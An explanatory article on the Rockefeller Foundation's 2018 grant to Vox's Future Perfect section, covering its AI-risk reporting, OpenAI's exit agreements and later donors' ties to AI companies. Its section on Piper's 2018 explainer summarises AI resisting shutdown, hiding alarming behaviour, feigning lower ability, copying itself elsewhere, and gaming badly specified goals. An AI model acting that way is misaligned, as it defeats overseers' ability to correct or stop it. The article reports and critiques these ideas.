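# The Rockefeller Foundation's 2018 Grant to Vox's Future Perfect

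## What did the Rockefeller Foundation pay for, and why?

Future Perfect is a section of the American news site Vox that reports on the world's problems from the perspective of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Vox launched it on 15 October 2018 with help from a $380,100 Rockefeller Foundation grant. A grant of this size still attracts interest mainly because the section became an early regular source of mainstream reporting on the risks of artificial intelligence (AI).

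Ezra Klein, Matt Yglesias and Melissa Bell founded Vox in 2014, according to InfluenceWatch, whose profile of the site is otherwise hostile. Vox, which is owned by Vox Media, specialises in explaining the news. Kelsey Piper, one of the first writers for its Future Perfect section, said in *Future Perfect* (2019), a talk to an effective altruism conference, that Vox's philosophy is that a smart reader with no background should be able to follow every article. She added that Vox has no official ideology but is associated with liberal American politics because of its founders' reputation.

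The Rockefeller Foundation is a private grant-making body in New York, built on the family's oil money. According to doc.surf's encyclopedia entry *Rockefeller Foundation*, its first grant, in December 1913, gave the American Red Cross $100,000 for a headquarters, and its most prominent fields since then have been public health and medical research. The foundation's 2018 tax return, *Form 990-PF Return of Private Foundation*, lists $4.44 billion in assets at the end of that year and $163.5 million in grants paid during the year.

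Effective altruism (EA) uses evidence and reasoning to find the ways of helping others that do the most good. Its adherents rank problems by importance (how large the problem is), tractability (how solvable it is) and neglectedness (how little attention it already gets). They consider neglectedness because an extra dollar or worker usually achieves more where few others are working. Using these tests, many effective altruists have chosen to focus on global poverty, animals in factory farms, and existential risks, meaning events such as engineered pandemics that could end or permanently cripple humanity. The founders of Future Perfect applied the tests of importance and neglectedness to choosing stories. In a newsletter for the section's first anniversary, Matthews recalled that he and Klein had debated for years what they would write about if their only instruction was to cover the most important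 things in the world, particularly those not already widely covered. According to Piper, Klein's answer was that they would "never write about anything but malaria".

### The grant on record

The Rockefeller Foundation's online archive lists a grant of $380,100 to Vox Media, dated 19 April 2018, almost six months before Future Perfect opened. The stated purpose is to expand Vox's coverage with a new digital section on "the policies, people and ideas that drive the modern altruist community". The amount is easy to misread because the archive puts each date above its grant and each amount below. In one of the foundation's lists, the $666,666 directly above Vox's entry belongs to a grant to the City University of New York.

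When Future Perfect opened, foundation spokesman Matt Herrick told Harvard's Nieman Lab that the grant would run for 14 months. Nieman Lab's article, *Will Vox's new section on effective altruism…well, do any good?* (2018), rounded the sum to $380,000. The grant averages $27,150 a month.

A reader who had only the one-sentence purpose statement would expect a section about philanthropists and the causes they support. The statement does not mention AI or existential risk, and it does not use the full phrase "effective altruism".

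The foundation's tax return lists a $250,000 payment to Vox Media in 2018, with the same purpose wording. The remaining $130,100 presumably fell due in 2019, since the grant's term ran into that year. The 2018 payment was about 0.15 per cent of what the foundation gave away that year.

The return also shows that the foundation classed Vox Media as a non-charity, with the same code, "NC", that it used for consultancies and other businesses. American tax law penalises a private foundation for a grant to a non-charity unless the foundation takes "expenditure responsibility", which means collecting reports from the recipient and checking that the money was spent on the agreed project. The Rockefeller Foundation declared that it had done so for its grants to non-charities. This duty gives a funder oversight of the spending, but does not require or entitle it to approve articles.

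The foundation also funded other news organisations. It paid the publisher of the *Guardian* $1 million in December 2016 and another $1 million in August 2018 for the newspaper's Cities section, to improve readers' understanding of how poor urban communities withstand shocks. It also gave the New York broadcaster WNET $150,000 for a documentary episode on the future of cities. Paying newsrooms to cover chosen subjects was therefore an established practice at the foundation by 2018, and the grant to Vox was much smaller than the *Guardian*'s.

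### Accounts of the motive

In explaining the grant, Herrick said that lifting as many people out of poverty as possible would take big ideas, and that "new people and organizations with wealth and means" were stepping forward to bet on them. The Vox project would explore the social impact of those efforts, which the foundation considered to be in the public interest. On Herrick's account, which closely matches the archive entry, the foundation was paying for journalism about a new generation of donors.

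Piper gave a different emphasis in February 2019, when Wiblin and Harris (2019) interviewed her for the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours. In *Kelsey Piper on whether journalists have room to write about important things*, she said the funder wanted "more coverage that's not tied to the news cycle" and focused on important issues, and that it gave the newsroom very little editorial direction. This is compatible with Herrick's account, which concerns a subject rather than a way of doing journalism. But Herrick spoke officially for the funder, while Piper was a new employee describing a negotiation that had finished before she was hired.

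According to a blunter account of the motive, Piper understood that the foundation wanted to see whether a single-minded outlet could do for altruistic centrism what the right-wing site Breitbart had done for conservative issues. This account is second-hand and deserves less weight, and nothing in Herrick's statement or the archive entry resembles it. If it is accurate, the foundation hoped to promote an outlook as well as fund a subject, and the light editorial direction Piper described would have meant relying on the staff's existing convictions.

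Piper told her audience in 2019 that she, Klein and Matthews were all effective altruists. Matthews had already written for Vox about effective altruism and about his decision to donate a kidney to a stranger. So the idea for the section came at least partly from the newsroom, whatever the funder had in mind. It is unclear who approached whom. Piper recalled that Matthews and Klein "jumped on" the opportunity when they heard of it, which suggests that the foundation's interest came first, but the two had been arguing about the underlying question since they worked at the *Washington Post*.

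### What the money bought

According to Piper, the grant paid for a few new writers, an editor and a social media manager, and let Dylan Matthews leave the politics beat to write for Future Perfect full time. Matthews was the lead writer and ran the section with Elbert Ventura, Vox's senior policy editor. Piper and Abby Higgins joined as writers, Byrd Pinkerton produced the podcast, and Sammy Fries, the engagement manager, handled the newsletter. Piper came from outside journalism. She had headed the writing team at the technology company Triplebyte, run Stanford's effective altruism group as a student, and kept a blog.

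A rough calculation suggests that the grant did not cover all of this. It was worth $27,150 a month, or about $326,000 a year. Divided among five posts (two new writers, Matthews, an editor and a social media manager), that is about $65,000 each, before benefits, travel or the cost of a podcast. Vox probably paid part of the cost or left some posts empty for part of the term. Turnover was quick. By February 2019, as Piper told Wiblin and Harris, only she and Matthews were writing for the section, though Sigal Samuel was about to join from *The Atlantic*.

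Future Perfect produced a weekly podcast, a twice-weekly newsletter and, by Piper's count, three or four articles in a normal week. The podcast's second season was about philanthropy, including how donors have shaped the values of the movements they support, for better and sometimes for worse.

Perhaps the grant's most valuable effect was to free Future Perfect from traffic targets. Many departments at Vox had to reach a set number of page views, but Future Perfect did not because its survival did not depend on advertising. Vox still sold advertisements against Future Perfect's articles and kept the income, but Piper described a popular article as "just a bonus" for the main business. The writers were only partly insulated, since they still wanted readers and watched the traffic numbers. Piper said that Vox had planned to keep the writing team even without grants, but would probably have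 dropped some of the stories that drew few readers and moved towards popular subjects such as plant-based meat and AI.

That answer helps to identify what the money added to Vox's coverage. Articles on global health and development rarely reached people beyond the section's regular readers, so a page-view target would have put them at most risk. Matthews listed work that he doubted Vox would have published otherwise: Piper on the closure of the charity No Lean Season, Stephanie Wykstra on microfinance, his own article on preventing suicides by pesticide, and the section's coverage of AI ethics and existential risk. He had reason to think well of his own section, but Piper's traffic figures support his judgement about the development stories.

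### The first year's results

Piper reported that her article on the backlash against plant-based meat reached 2.5 million people within a few days. She estimated that about 10,000 people read almost everything the section published. She also said that Barack Obama had recommended some of its articles and that senators often shared articles about their own policies.

The larger audience figure is the reach of a single article, on a subject that was in the news because the meat-substitute company Beyond Meat had recently gone public and fast-food chains were adding plant-based burgers. The smaller figure, one reader for every 250 who saw that article, is the better guide to how many people were getting a steady education in effective altruism. Both are round numbers that Piper gave in a talk.

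GiveWell, which researches charities and recommends the most cost-effective, asks its donors why they gave. Piper said that those who cited Vox gave roughly $250,000 in 2018. The figure may be too low, as she argued, because some people give directly to the charities GiveWell recommends and others leave the question blank.

There are stronger reasons not to credit the whole sum to Future Perfect. The section existed for only the last eleven weeks of 2018, and Vox had published articles about effective giving for years before that. Piper replied that most donations arrive in November and December, so the section probably deserved some of the credit, though "clearly" not all of it. She expected the 2019 figures to be more decisive. Even a precise count of donors who named Vox would not show how many of them would have given the money to an equally good charity anyway. And even taken at face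 value, the $250,000 is less than the grant. The donations from the first months therefore do not show that the foundation's money did more good at Vox than it would have done at a GiveWell charity, but the foundation had asked for coverage rather than donations.

Piper was more tentative about other benefits. Millions of readers might become a little more used to asking how well a charity works, and a few might join the movement. Publicity might also help new products. She thought each mention of plant-based meat had led more diners to ask for it and more restaurants to stock it. She warned that some of these hopes would turn out to be wrong.

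### Early criticism

Effective altruists had mixed feelings about a news section that the public would take to speak for them. Piper (2018) described their concerns in *Vox has a new department, Future Perfect, covering the world*, a launch-day post on the EA Forum, the movement's discussion site. Ideas might be watered down as they spread, and a movement that grew too fast might give newcomers outdated career advice. She stressed that the section would look at the world through an effective altruist lens but would not represent the movement. The name helped to keep the two separate. Neither side wanted to call the section "Effective Altruism Vox", because the movement feared being blamed for the section's mistakes and the newsroom wanted editorial independence, meaning that outsiders have no say in what it covers or concludes.

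In January 2019 a post on the same forum criticised the quality of the section's journalism. The following month Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours asked Piper about several related doubts, including whether effective altruism risked coming to look partisan and whether short articles can convey complicated ideas. Piper largely agreed with the critics on the last point. She told Wiblin and Harris that very few complicated ideas will stick after one 2,000-word article, and that a writer cannot claim to have done good merely because many people read a piece. But she argued that an article can interest someone enough to read more, and that many articles over time can achieve things a single article can't.

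Other sceptics doubted that general reporting on global catastrophes helps prevent them. Piper replied that when a young person decides to work on such a risk, it matters whether family and friends have read about the problem and find the choice sensible, or think that the person has joined a cult. Her argument is plausible, but she conceded that this effect is very hard to quantify.

None of this answers a charge of inaccuracy. Future Perfect comes closest to doing so by publishing numbered forecasts, such as its 16 predictions for 2019. Piper did not expect the forecasts to make the writers look especially good, but she argued that journalists who want readers to trust their view of the future should show them how often they have been right. This holds the writers accountable for their judgement about future events, but it would not catch a misread study or a misleading headline.

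Matthews wrote in the anniversary newsletter that what the section had got wrong was leaving gaps in its coverage. He wished he had written more about animal welfare, and he thought he understood too little about politics and economics in China and India, on which the future of poverty depends.

### The decision not to renew

By the anniversary, the Rockefeller Foundation had decided not to renew the grant. "They weren't super unhappy with us or anything," Piper said, but the project was "a stretch outside of what they normally do". Other funders had already agreed to keep the section going in much the same form for another year.

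The foundation's other grants make that explanation believable, but the stretch must have been the subject matter, not the idea of paying for a section of a news site. The foundation had already paid for the *Guardian*'s Cities section, and renewed its support there in the same year that it funded Vox. Cities covered urban resilience, a field in which the foundation ran its own programmes. Future Perfect covered poverty, a familiar subject for the foundation, but also factory farming, the reliability of scientific research and the survival of humanity, and the foundation let the writers choose among them.

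## How did Future Perfect report on the risks of AI?

On 21 December 2018, nine weeks after Future Perfect launched, Vox published Kelsey Piper's *The case for taking AI seriously as a threat to humanity* (2018), a long explainer built around nine questions. The EA Handbook (2020), a set of introductory readings on the EA Forum, linked to the explainer under the heading of risks from AI.

### The 2018 argument

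Piper first distinguished narrow AI, which beats people at one well-defined task such as chess, from general AI, which would surpass them in many fields. Nobody had built general AI in 2018, but she argued that narrow AI was becoming less narrow. Programmers once wrote separate rules for each job: edge detectors for pictures, rules of thumb for chess, linguistics for translation. Now they could let a system learn for itself, and the same methods worked for vision, language and video games.

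She then argued that human-level AI was possible and might not be far off. A shortage of computing power had held the field back for most of its history, and methods that had looked useless worked well once researchers could run them on more powerful computers. The cost of computing was still falling, by an estimated factor of ten every ten years. Progress might also come from what researchers call recursive self-improvement. An AI system that was worse than people at everything except engineering AI could build a better AI engineer, which could then build an even better one.

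Piper wrote that the danger comes from machines that are very good at pursuing a goal their makers specified badly. One of her examples came from a list compiled by Victoria Krakovna, a researcher at the AI company DeepMind. Researchers wanted simulated creatures to learn to jump, and scored them by how far their feet rose above the ground. The creatures grew into tall poles and did flips, which earned high scores without jumping.

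A badly specified goal in a simulation harms nobody. To explain why one might do harm in a more powerful system, Piper cited a 2009 paper by the computer scientist Steve Omohundro, who argued that almost any goal gives a system reasons to gather resources, improve itself and resist shutdown. A chess program that could foresee someone turning it off mid-game would have a reason to prevent it, even if its makers had not given it any wish to survive, because it cannot win once it is off.

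Piper doubted that people could rely on switching off a dangerous AI system. A capable system could predict what would alarm its operators and hide it, or pretend to be less able than it was. If it had internet access, it could copy itself to other machines. Caution by some developers would not be enough, because many companies and governments would be building such systems and the least cautious could endanger everyone.

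The rest of Piper's case was that AI safety was neglected. She cited an estimate that about 50 people in the world worked full time on technical AI safety. She compared this to climate research in which almost all researchers were managing current droughts and wildfires, and only about 50 were working on a plan to turn things around. Her conclusion was milder than her alarming title, saying that humanity should be doing its homework whether or not it should be afraid.

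The argument is weakest where it moves from the jumping creatures to Omohundro's paper. Piper wrote that AI systems already worked to preserve themselves and gather resources, and that this took the form of "weird glitches in games". But in the glitches she described, systems exploited a bad measurement or a bug, and none protected itself. A reader could accept every example and still doubt that a chess program would ever try to preserve itself. Piper also wrote, imprecisely, that most AI experts considered AI a much larger extinction risk than climate change. To support this, she cited the opinion of people who study existential risks, a different and much smaller group.

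Piper included the views of sceptics. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, had written that experts did not regard superintelligent AI as a threat, and Facebook's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, argued that people should not fear AI. Piper pointed out that LeCun still wanted someone to work on safety, and suggested that the two camps were closer than they looked. They did agree in principle, but they could still disagree about how much money and talent the problem deserved, which is the main question for an effective altruist. Piper also disclosed that she had donated in 2017 and 2018 to the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, one of the safety organisations she described.

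### What has happened since 2018

Parts of the article went out of date quickly. Piper wrote that nobody knew how to design a system that reads a book and retains an understanding of the concepts, but chatbots now summarise books and answer questions about them. She introduced OpenAI as a non-profit less than three years old. By April 2025 investors valued it at $300 billion, according to Goldman's *12 former OpenAI employees asked to be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit* (2025). She also quoted a paper's claim that public policy on artificial general intelligence (AGI) could be said not to exist. California now has a Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and OpenAI's *Raising Concerns Policy* (2026) allows the company's staff to report breaches of it to the state's attorney general.

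The first two of these changes strengthen Piper's case. The statements about what AI could not do aged worst, while her main point about capability has held up well: general learning methods would achieve more with more computing power. In *The AI people have been right a lot* (2026), Dylan Matthews recalls that even most computer scientists did not expect deep learning, the method behind these systems, to scale as far as it has.

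A badly specified goal matters more in a powerful system than in a weak one, but greater capability alone does not show whether Omohundro was right about goals. That depends on what powerful systems do when someone tries to correct or stop them.

### The case for publicity and the case against

Piper expected little of any single article, but she hoped repeated coverage would make working on AI safety seem as respectable as working to make organ donation safer. By February 2019, when Robert Wiblin interviewed her, some people had told her that her AI article gave them a clear explanation to point to, which was one small sign of success.

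Some effective altruists feared that publicity about AI's risks would do harm, and Piper took the fear seriously and explained it at their 2019 conference. In the simple story about AI, technology companies will probably do something stupid, and governments should regulate them before they do. In the harder story, any developer, including a government or a non-profit, will face technical problems so difficult that the results will probably be bad even under rules that had seemed very conservative. If journalists persuade millions of people of the simple story and the harder one turns out to be true, the public may have backed the wrong remedy and have little patience left for another.

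Piper's own doubts about single articles make this worry more serious. If readers retain little of a complicated argument, they are more likely to remember the simple story. In her 2018 article, Piper mostly told the more complicated one, and wrote that nobody yet knew the right precautions, however willing they were to take them. But she could not control which part readers remembered. She asked her audience to email her when an article seemed to be doing more harm than good. Reporters often ask for criticism, but Piper was asking members of a movement she both covered and belonged to where to put more emphasis and where coverage might backfire.

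The two stories imply different priorities, but they are compatible. If the technical problem is as hard as described in the second story, the public needs to hear from people inside the companies who can see things going wrong. In May 2024 Piper reported that OpenAI had required former employees to keep quiet or lose money they had already earned.

### OpenAI's exit agreements

In one week that month, OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, lost both leaders of its superalignment team, which worked on the safety of AI more capable than people. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder and the chief scientist, left, as did Jan Leike, whose first public explanation was "I resigned." Other former employees were saying almost nothing. On Friday 17 May, Piper (2024) offered a reason for this silence in *ChatGPT can talk, but OpenAI employees sure can't*. She had seen the company's exit agreement, which barred departing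 staff from criticising OpenAI for the rest of their lives. Even acknowledging that the agreement existed would violate it.

Anyone who refused to sign, or who signed and broke the promise, could lose all their vested equity, the stake in the company they had already earned. For many, this was probably worth millions of dollars. Confidentiality agreements are common in Silicon Valley, but companies there rarely enforce them by putting earned pay at risk. A California employment lawyer later told Vox that the threat was "egregious and unusual". One former employee, Daniel Kokotajlo, had confirmed publicly that he gave up what would probably have become a huge sum in order to leave without signing.

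After the article appeared, an OpenAI spokesperson told Piper that the company had never cancelled anyone's vested equity and would not do so if people declined to sign. Her sources understood this to be a policy change. When she asked whether it was, the spokesperson replied, "This statement reflects reality."

The next day, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, admitted in a post on X that the exit documents had contained a provision about cancelling equity, and said the company was changing the wording. He repeated that OpenAI had never used the provision, and wrote, "i did not know this was happening and i should have". Jason Kwon, the chief strategy officer, told staff in a message that Vox obtained that the provision dated from 2019 and that his team had noticed it about a month earlier.

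On 22 May Vox published a second report, based on hundreds of pages of leaked documents. Kwon had signed a letter telling departing staff that they must sign a release within 60 days to keep their vested equity. The incorporation papers of the holding company that managed the equity gave OpenAI sweeping power to cancel it or block its sale. Altman had signed them on 10 April 2023, and all three signatures on the page were his. OpenAI did not answer when Vox asked whether this contradicted his statement.

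The signed papers make Altman's ignorance harder to believe, though he may have been telling the truth, since a busy executive may not read every clause he signs. If he was ignorant, he signed away his employees' security without checking the documents. Kwon's position is more awkward because the sentence in his letter was short and plain.

The documents also showed how OpenAI had pressured former employees to sign. In two cases it gave them seven days and resisted when they asked for more time, warning one that refusing could affect their equity. Another former employee took legal advice and declined to sign. The company then stopped threatening to cancel his equity and told him instead that he would not be able to sell it. OpenAI is privately owned, so its staff usually have to wait for the company to organise a sale, known as a tender offer, before they can sell their shares. If OpenAI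 excluded someone from every tender offer, their shares might be worth millions on paper but earn them nothing, and the company could still truthfully say that it had never taken back anyone's equity.

OpenAI made its larger concessions that same day, telling Vox that it was removing non-disparagement clauses from its standard exit papers and releasing former employees from existing ones, unless the promise was mutual. Altman, Kwon and the chief operating officer, Brad Lightcap, took questions on the agreements at a staff meeting, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Leaders Address Staff Concerns Over Equity, Johansson* (2024). Bloomberg's *OpenAI Releases Former Staffers From Non-Disparagement Clauses* (2024) reported that on 23 May the company wrote to former staff that they would keep their vested equity whether or not they had signed.

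Piper had also called on OpenAI to promise not to exclude anyone from share sales for refusing to sign or for criticising the company. In June OpenAI told employees that current and former staff could take part equally in its annual tender offers. According to Fortune (2024), earlier offers had made it harder for former employees to take part and had penalised those who joined competitors. But in May OpenAI had told Vox that former employees had always been eligible to sell at the same price wherever they worked. Both accounts can be true only if the penalty affected something other than the price.

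Vox's reporting probably made OpenAI's changes faster and broader. Kwon said the company had found the problem before any journalist did, but Altman's first apology dealt only with equity, and OpenAI released people from their promises of silence only after five days of publicity and anger among its own staff. Bloomberg traced the employees' complaints to Vox's reporting.

Brian Schatz and four other senators cited both reports in a U.S. Senate letter (2024) dated 22 July, alongside work by the *New York Times* and the *Washington Post*. They asked Altman to confirm that OpenAI would not enforce permanent non-disparagement agreements, and to give up other ways of penalising critics, such as blocking share sales. NDTV reported that Kwon pledged in reply not to enforce the agreements except in specific cases.

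People still dispute what Altman knew. In April 2025, twelve former employees asked a federal judge to let them be heard in Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. One of them, Todor Markov, declared that Altman had lied to staff about how much he knew of the agreements. Markov worked for a rival, Anthropic, but told Goldman that much of his savings was in OpenAI equity, so he stood to lose money if Musk won. A jury found for OpenAI in May 2026, according to KTVU's *Federal jury verdict sides with OpenAI's Altman over Elon Musk* (2026). The case was about OpenAI's turn towards profit and whether Musk had sued too late, so the verdict does not settle whether Markov was right.

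OpenAI now bans retaliation against staff who raise concerns in good faith, runs an anonymous reporting line and lets staff go to outside authorities without telling the company first. However, in the 2026 policy OpenAI lists media leaks of confidential information as misconduct, and when announcing the policy it noted that former employees must still protect trade secrets. A former employee can now criticise OpenAI, but passing internal documents to a journalist, as Piper's sources did, would still be risky.

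### Matthews changes his mind

Dylan Matthews, Future Perfect's lead writer, was at first sceptical about the risks of AI. When he attended EA Global, the effective altruism movement's conference, in 2015, he thought of effective altruists mainly as people who paid for bednets and campaigned against cages for hens. Most of the people he met there wanted to talk about AI. He wrote in an article for Vox that he feared speculation about a technology that did not exist was distracting a movement that could do great good for poor people and animals. Most of the effective altruists he knew thought the article was very bad, and the organisers stopped letting journalists treat the conference as on the record.

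By April 2026 Matthews had left journalism and was working for the grant-maker formerly called Open Philanthropy. He wrote that it was "extremely, extremely obvious" that he had been wrong, and gave two reasons for his mistake. He had assumed that if AI were so important, mainstream computer scientists, banks and insurers would already be preparing for it. He had also considered himself a "grumpy empiricist" and distrusted any argument that needed much imagination. He could take self-driving cars seriously because companies were already testing them, but not a machine that could outsmart a human.

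Matthews retracts less than the essay's title suggests. He regrets dismissing the possibility that AI would improve quickly and transform society. He does not say that he should have accepted any particular estimate of the danger, and he notes that the people he met in 2015 disagreed among themselves. He now gives weight to the community's forecasts because several recent ones were good. For example, Leopold Aschenbrenner projected in 2024 that investment in AI infrastructure would reach $520 billion in 2026, and Matthews says it is on course to reach $650–700 billion.

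Forecasts like these are a good reason to trust the group on the pace of progress, but a weaker one to trust it on whether people will lose control of advanced AI, since someone can be right about spending and still be wrong about control. Matthews also picks his examples with hindsight, from people who turned out to be right, although he does mention the Extropians, an earlier group of futurists, as a case where such speculation went badly wrong.

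The title of a reply by the blogger henryaj, *Maybe it was worse to be right about AI*, suggests a harsher test of the early believers, based on whether they did any good. Matthews singles out three people he met in 2015, including Chris Olah, who went on to co-found Anthropic, and Amanda Askell, who shapes the personality of its AI model, Claude. Matthews treats these careers as proof of impact, but a reader who thinks that companies racing to build AI are the main danger could count the same careers as part of the harm.

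### Would Vox have covered AI risk without the grant?

Vox had published Matthews's sceptical article on the risks of AI three years before the Rockefeller grant, so its coverage of the subject did not begin with the grant. Matthews and Piper, the two people best placed to judge what the grant added, seem to disagree. In autumn 2019, Matthews doubted that Vox would have published the section's work on AI ethics and existential risk without the grant. Piper expected at the time that, without grants, the writers would have stayed and devoted more of their work to AI, because it drew readers.

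Matthews and Piper were probably answering different questions. Matthews was imagining a Vox that had never opened the section. Piper was replying to a moderator who asked whether the existing section's traffic could support it without protection from advertising pressure. Both can be right if the grant helped start the AI coverage but was not needed to keep it going.

Piper's career is the best evidence that the grant helped at the start. It paid for new writers, and Piper, who had never worked in journalism, was one of the first. She wrote both the 2018 explainer and the OpenAI reports, and Vox might not have hired her without the grant. The money may also have affected what kind of AI story she could write, since an editor with a page-view target might have preferred news of the latest product to an explainer with nine questions about goals and off switches.

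The grant's influence on AI coverage must have faded after that. ChatGPT made OpenAI famous in 2022, and from then on any general news site had commercial reasons to write about AI. By May 2024, the Rockefeller money had been gone for more than four years. At most, the foundation contributed to the OpenAI story by helping to hire, in 2018, the reporter who received the documents.

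## Who paid for Future Perfect after 2019, and do its funders have a stake in AI?

Future Perfect's largest known donor since Rockefeller is the BEMC Foundation, run by James McClave and Emily Berger, a married couple who work at the New York trading firm Jane Street. McClave was an early investor in the AI company Anthropic, so Future Perfect has relied on money from someone who stood to profit from a company it covers. Separately, Anthropic's rival OpenAI signed an agreement with Vox Media in May 2024 to use the publisher's journalism.

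### The donor list

Vox named Future Perfect's major donors on a 2021 fundraising page, *Support Future Perfect*. The EA Forum's entry on Future Perfect gives the list as of October 2021, and Vox has since added the Bankman-Fried family's foundation to it.

| Donor | Years | Description |
|---|---|---|
| Rockefeller Foundation | 2018–2019 | Private foundation in New York |
| James McClave | 2020 | Trader at Jane Street |
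| Animal Charity Evaluators | 2020–2021 | Organisation that recommends charities working to help animals |
| BEMC Foundation | From 2021 | Private foundation run by McClave and Berger |
| Building a Stronger Future | 2022–2023 | Family foundation of Sam and Gabe Bankman-Fried |

McClave gave first in his own name and then through BEMC, so one household has supported the section for most of its existence. BEMC gave Future Perfect about $2.5 million, more than six times the Rockefeller grant, according to CNN's *One of the top donors to a pro-Biden dark-money group* (Tolan 2024). GrantExec's *Bemc Foundation*, a summary of the foundation's tax filings, lists one payment of $611,527 for the section's operations, BEMC's only grant that year. GrantExec lists the payment under 2023, but Granted AI, another grants database, dates it to the 2021 financial year.

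In 2021 BEMC's money paid for the section's first reporting fellows. Future Perfect had a team of eight by that December; Piper had counted three writers two years earlier. A donor who funds general operations has less say over the journalism than one who funds a particular series, because the editors decide how to use the money. But a section that spends the money on salaries has more to lose if the donor leaves.

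Animal Charity Evaluators has no obvious stake in AI. But it had an interest in the section's regular coverage of factory farming, since the charities it recommends depend on public concern about animals.

### Which money would the section refuse?

Piper told her audience in 2019 that Future Perfect probably would not take money directly from Open Philanthropy or the Centre for Effective Altruism. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, is a large grant-maker with close ties to effective altruism, and the Centre runs much of the movement's shared work. Piper thought their money would make it harder for readers, "and possibly us", to feel that the writers could say what they thought. She also promised that the section would cover GiveWell in detail if it turned out to be fraudulently buying yachts.

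In the same talk she invited effective altruists to help the section grow, saying "we'll take your money". She distinguished the movement's individual supporters from its central institutions, which Future Perfect might have to investigate. That distinction makes sense for reporting on effective altruism, but it helps less with a private donor like McClave, whose conflict of interest comes from the shares he bought.

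Vox's policy is to keep editorial decisions apart from fundraising. Its site-wide *Ethics and Guidelines* (2026) states that grants and gifts do not affect its editorial independence, and Vox promises that funders will never cause it to remove an article. Piper made a weaker claim, allowing that some donors' money might affect the writers. For the donors it does accept, Vox mainly addresses this by telling readers about them.

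The guidelines require disclosure when Vox writes about a company with which it has "a current grant funding or investment relationship". Read literally, this rule would not cover McClave's shares in Anthropic, because Vox's relationship is with his foundation, and it would not clearly cover a licensing agreement with OpenAI. Under a second rule, Vox discloses other conflicts "when editorially appropriate", so editors decide whether to disclose indirect ties. Vox has disclosed both McClave's shares and the OpenAI agreement.

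### McClave's investment in Anthropic

On 28 May 2021, Anthropic announced its first large funding round, which raised $124 million, and named McClave among the investors (Anthropic, 2021). He invested again in the second round, in 2022, which Anthropic said Sam Bankman-Fried led. The people behind two of the foundations on Future Perfect's donor list had therefore invested in the same AI company.

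The size of McClave's stake in Anthropic is not public. Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz also invested in the first round, and put Anthropic stock into his foundation, Good Ventures. According to Bass (2026), a critic of Anthropic, that stock was worth $500 million early in 2025 and more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later. If McClave kept his shares, their value has probably risen steeply too.

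Future Perfect had reason to disclose the tie from the day Anthropic announced its investors. That same day, *Future perfect newsletter* (Piper, 2021) introduced readers to the new company and its plan to build tools for understanding AI systems. The earliest known disclosure came in 2023, when Vox published a long report on Anthropic that listed McClave among the company's investors and told readers that grants from his foundation partly funded Future Perfect. It is unclear whether Vox told readers about the tie before then.

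Vox was still disclosing the tie in March 2026. It noted in *The AI industry's civil war* (2026) that BEMC's "major funder was also an early investor in Anthropic" and had no editorial input. This note is less informative than the 2023 one because it does not name McClave or make clear whether he still owns the shares. Two articles are too few to show how consistently Vox disclosed the tie in the years between.

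McClave could benefit if the section's journalism helped Anthropic, whether by praising the company or by damaging its competitors. Even articles that never mention Anthropic could help it if they persuade readers that AI is dangerous, because Anthropic presents itself as the careful developer and campaigns for safety rules. Accelerationists, who want AI to advance as fast as possible, argue that such rules would protect established companies from start-ups that cannot afford large compliance teams. McClave could get any of these benefits without contacting an editor, and a newsroom that hopes for another grant might avoid a story without being asked.

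### Vox Media's agreement with OpenAI

Vox Media announced its agreement with OpenAI on 29 May 2024, a week after Vox published Piper's second report on the company's exit agreements. According to OpenAI's *A Content and Product Partnership with Vox Media* (2024), ChatGPT can draw on articles from Vox Media's publications, with credit and links. OpenAI can use the archives to improve its technology, and Vox Media can use OpenAI's tools to build products and target its advertisements better. The announcement did not give a price. It included a statement from Brad Lightcap, who had faced OpenAI's staff over the exit agreements days earlier.

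The agreement could bias coverage in the opposite direction from McClave's investment, because it gave Vox Media a commercial reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. The tie is also closer in one respect, since OpenAI deals with the parent company, whose executives have power over the whole newsroom, while McClave's foundation pays for one section.

Journalists at Vox Media learned of the deal from the announcement, and many objected. The New York Magazine Union, which represents staff at another Vox Media publication, complained that managers had made the deal while refusing to discuss the union's proposals on AI. *Journalists 'Deeply Troubled' By OpenAI's Content Deals With Vox, The Atlantic*, by Edwards and Belanger, describes similar complaints elsewhere, as well as Piper's reaction. She was frustrated that the company had not consulted its writers, but Vox's editor in chief had assured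 her in writing that nobody would interfere with her reporting.

Bryan Walsh, Vox's editorial director and a member of the Future Perfect team since at least 2021, criticised the deal in a Vox article headed "This article is OpenAI training data". Edwards and Belanger noted that he compared AI companies' demand for text to the philosopher Nick Bostrom's thought experiment about an AI system that turns everything it can reach into paperclips.

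This public criticism is good evidence that the agreement did not silence the staff in its first days. But the assurance Piper received is weaker protection than it looks. She had just embarrassed OpenAI in front of a national audience, so interfering with her work would have caused a scandal. A less prominent reporter might not have received such a promise, and the promise to Piper does not bind Vox to treat her successors the same way.

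By March 2026 Vox was disclosing both ties. *The AI industry's civil war* has a separate note on Vox Media's partnership with OpenAI where the article turns to OpenAI's contract with the Pentagon.

### Has either tie changed the coverage?

There is no known case of McClave, Berger or OpenAI asking Vox to change or drop an article. But undue influence would be hard to detect from outside, so the coverage itself is better evidence.

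McClave's investment in Anthropic cannot have caused Future Perfect to take up AI risk, because Piper's 2018 explainer came out more than two years before Anthropic announced its first investors, and before McClave appeared on the donor list. More plausibly, he supported Future Perfect because he already shared its concerns, although the couple declined to comment when Tolan contacted them. If so, the money helped sustain an existing point of view, which is a form of influence even if no article changed.

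Vox has also published unfavourable coverage of Anthropic. In the 2023 report, it suggested that the company's argument for needing billions of dollars might be self-serving, and quoted an academic who thought the leading labs should stop developing more powerful models. In March 2026, Vox reported that Anthropic had abandoned a pledge to stop training more powerful models if it could no longer understand and control them, and treated this as a sign that companies cannot police themselves.

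The same article is harder on OpenAI. It suggests that the company's position on mass surveillance was more opportunistic than principled, while it explains Anthropic's reasons for dropping its pledge at some length and doesn't question their sincerity. A writer with no ties to either company could have reached the same verdict, though a suspicious reader might suspect that McClave's interest influenced it. Anthropic had just lost government business by refusing to let the Pentagon use Claude for mass surveillance, and OpenAI had taken a contract that seemed to allow it.

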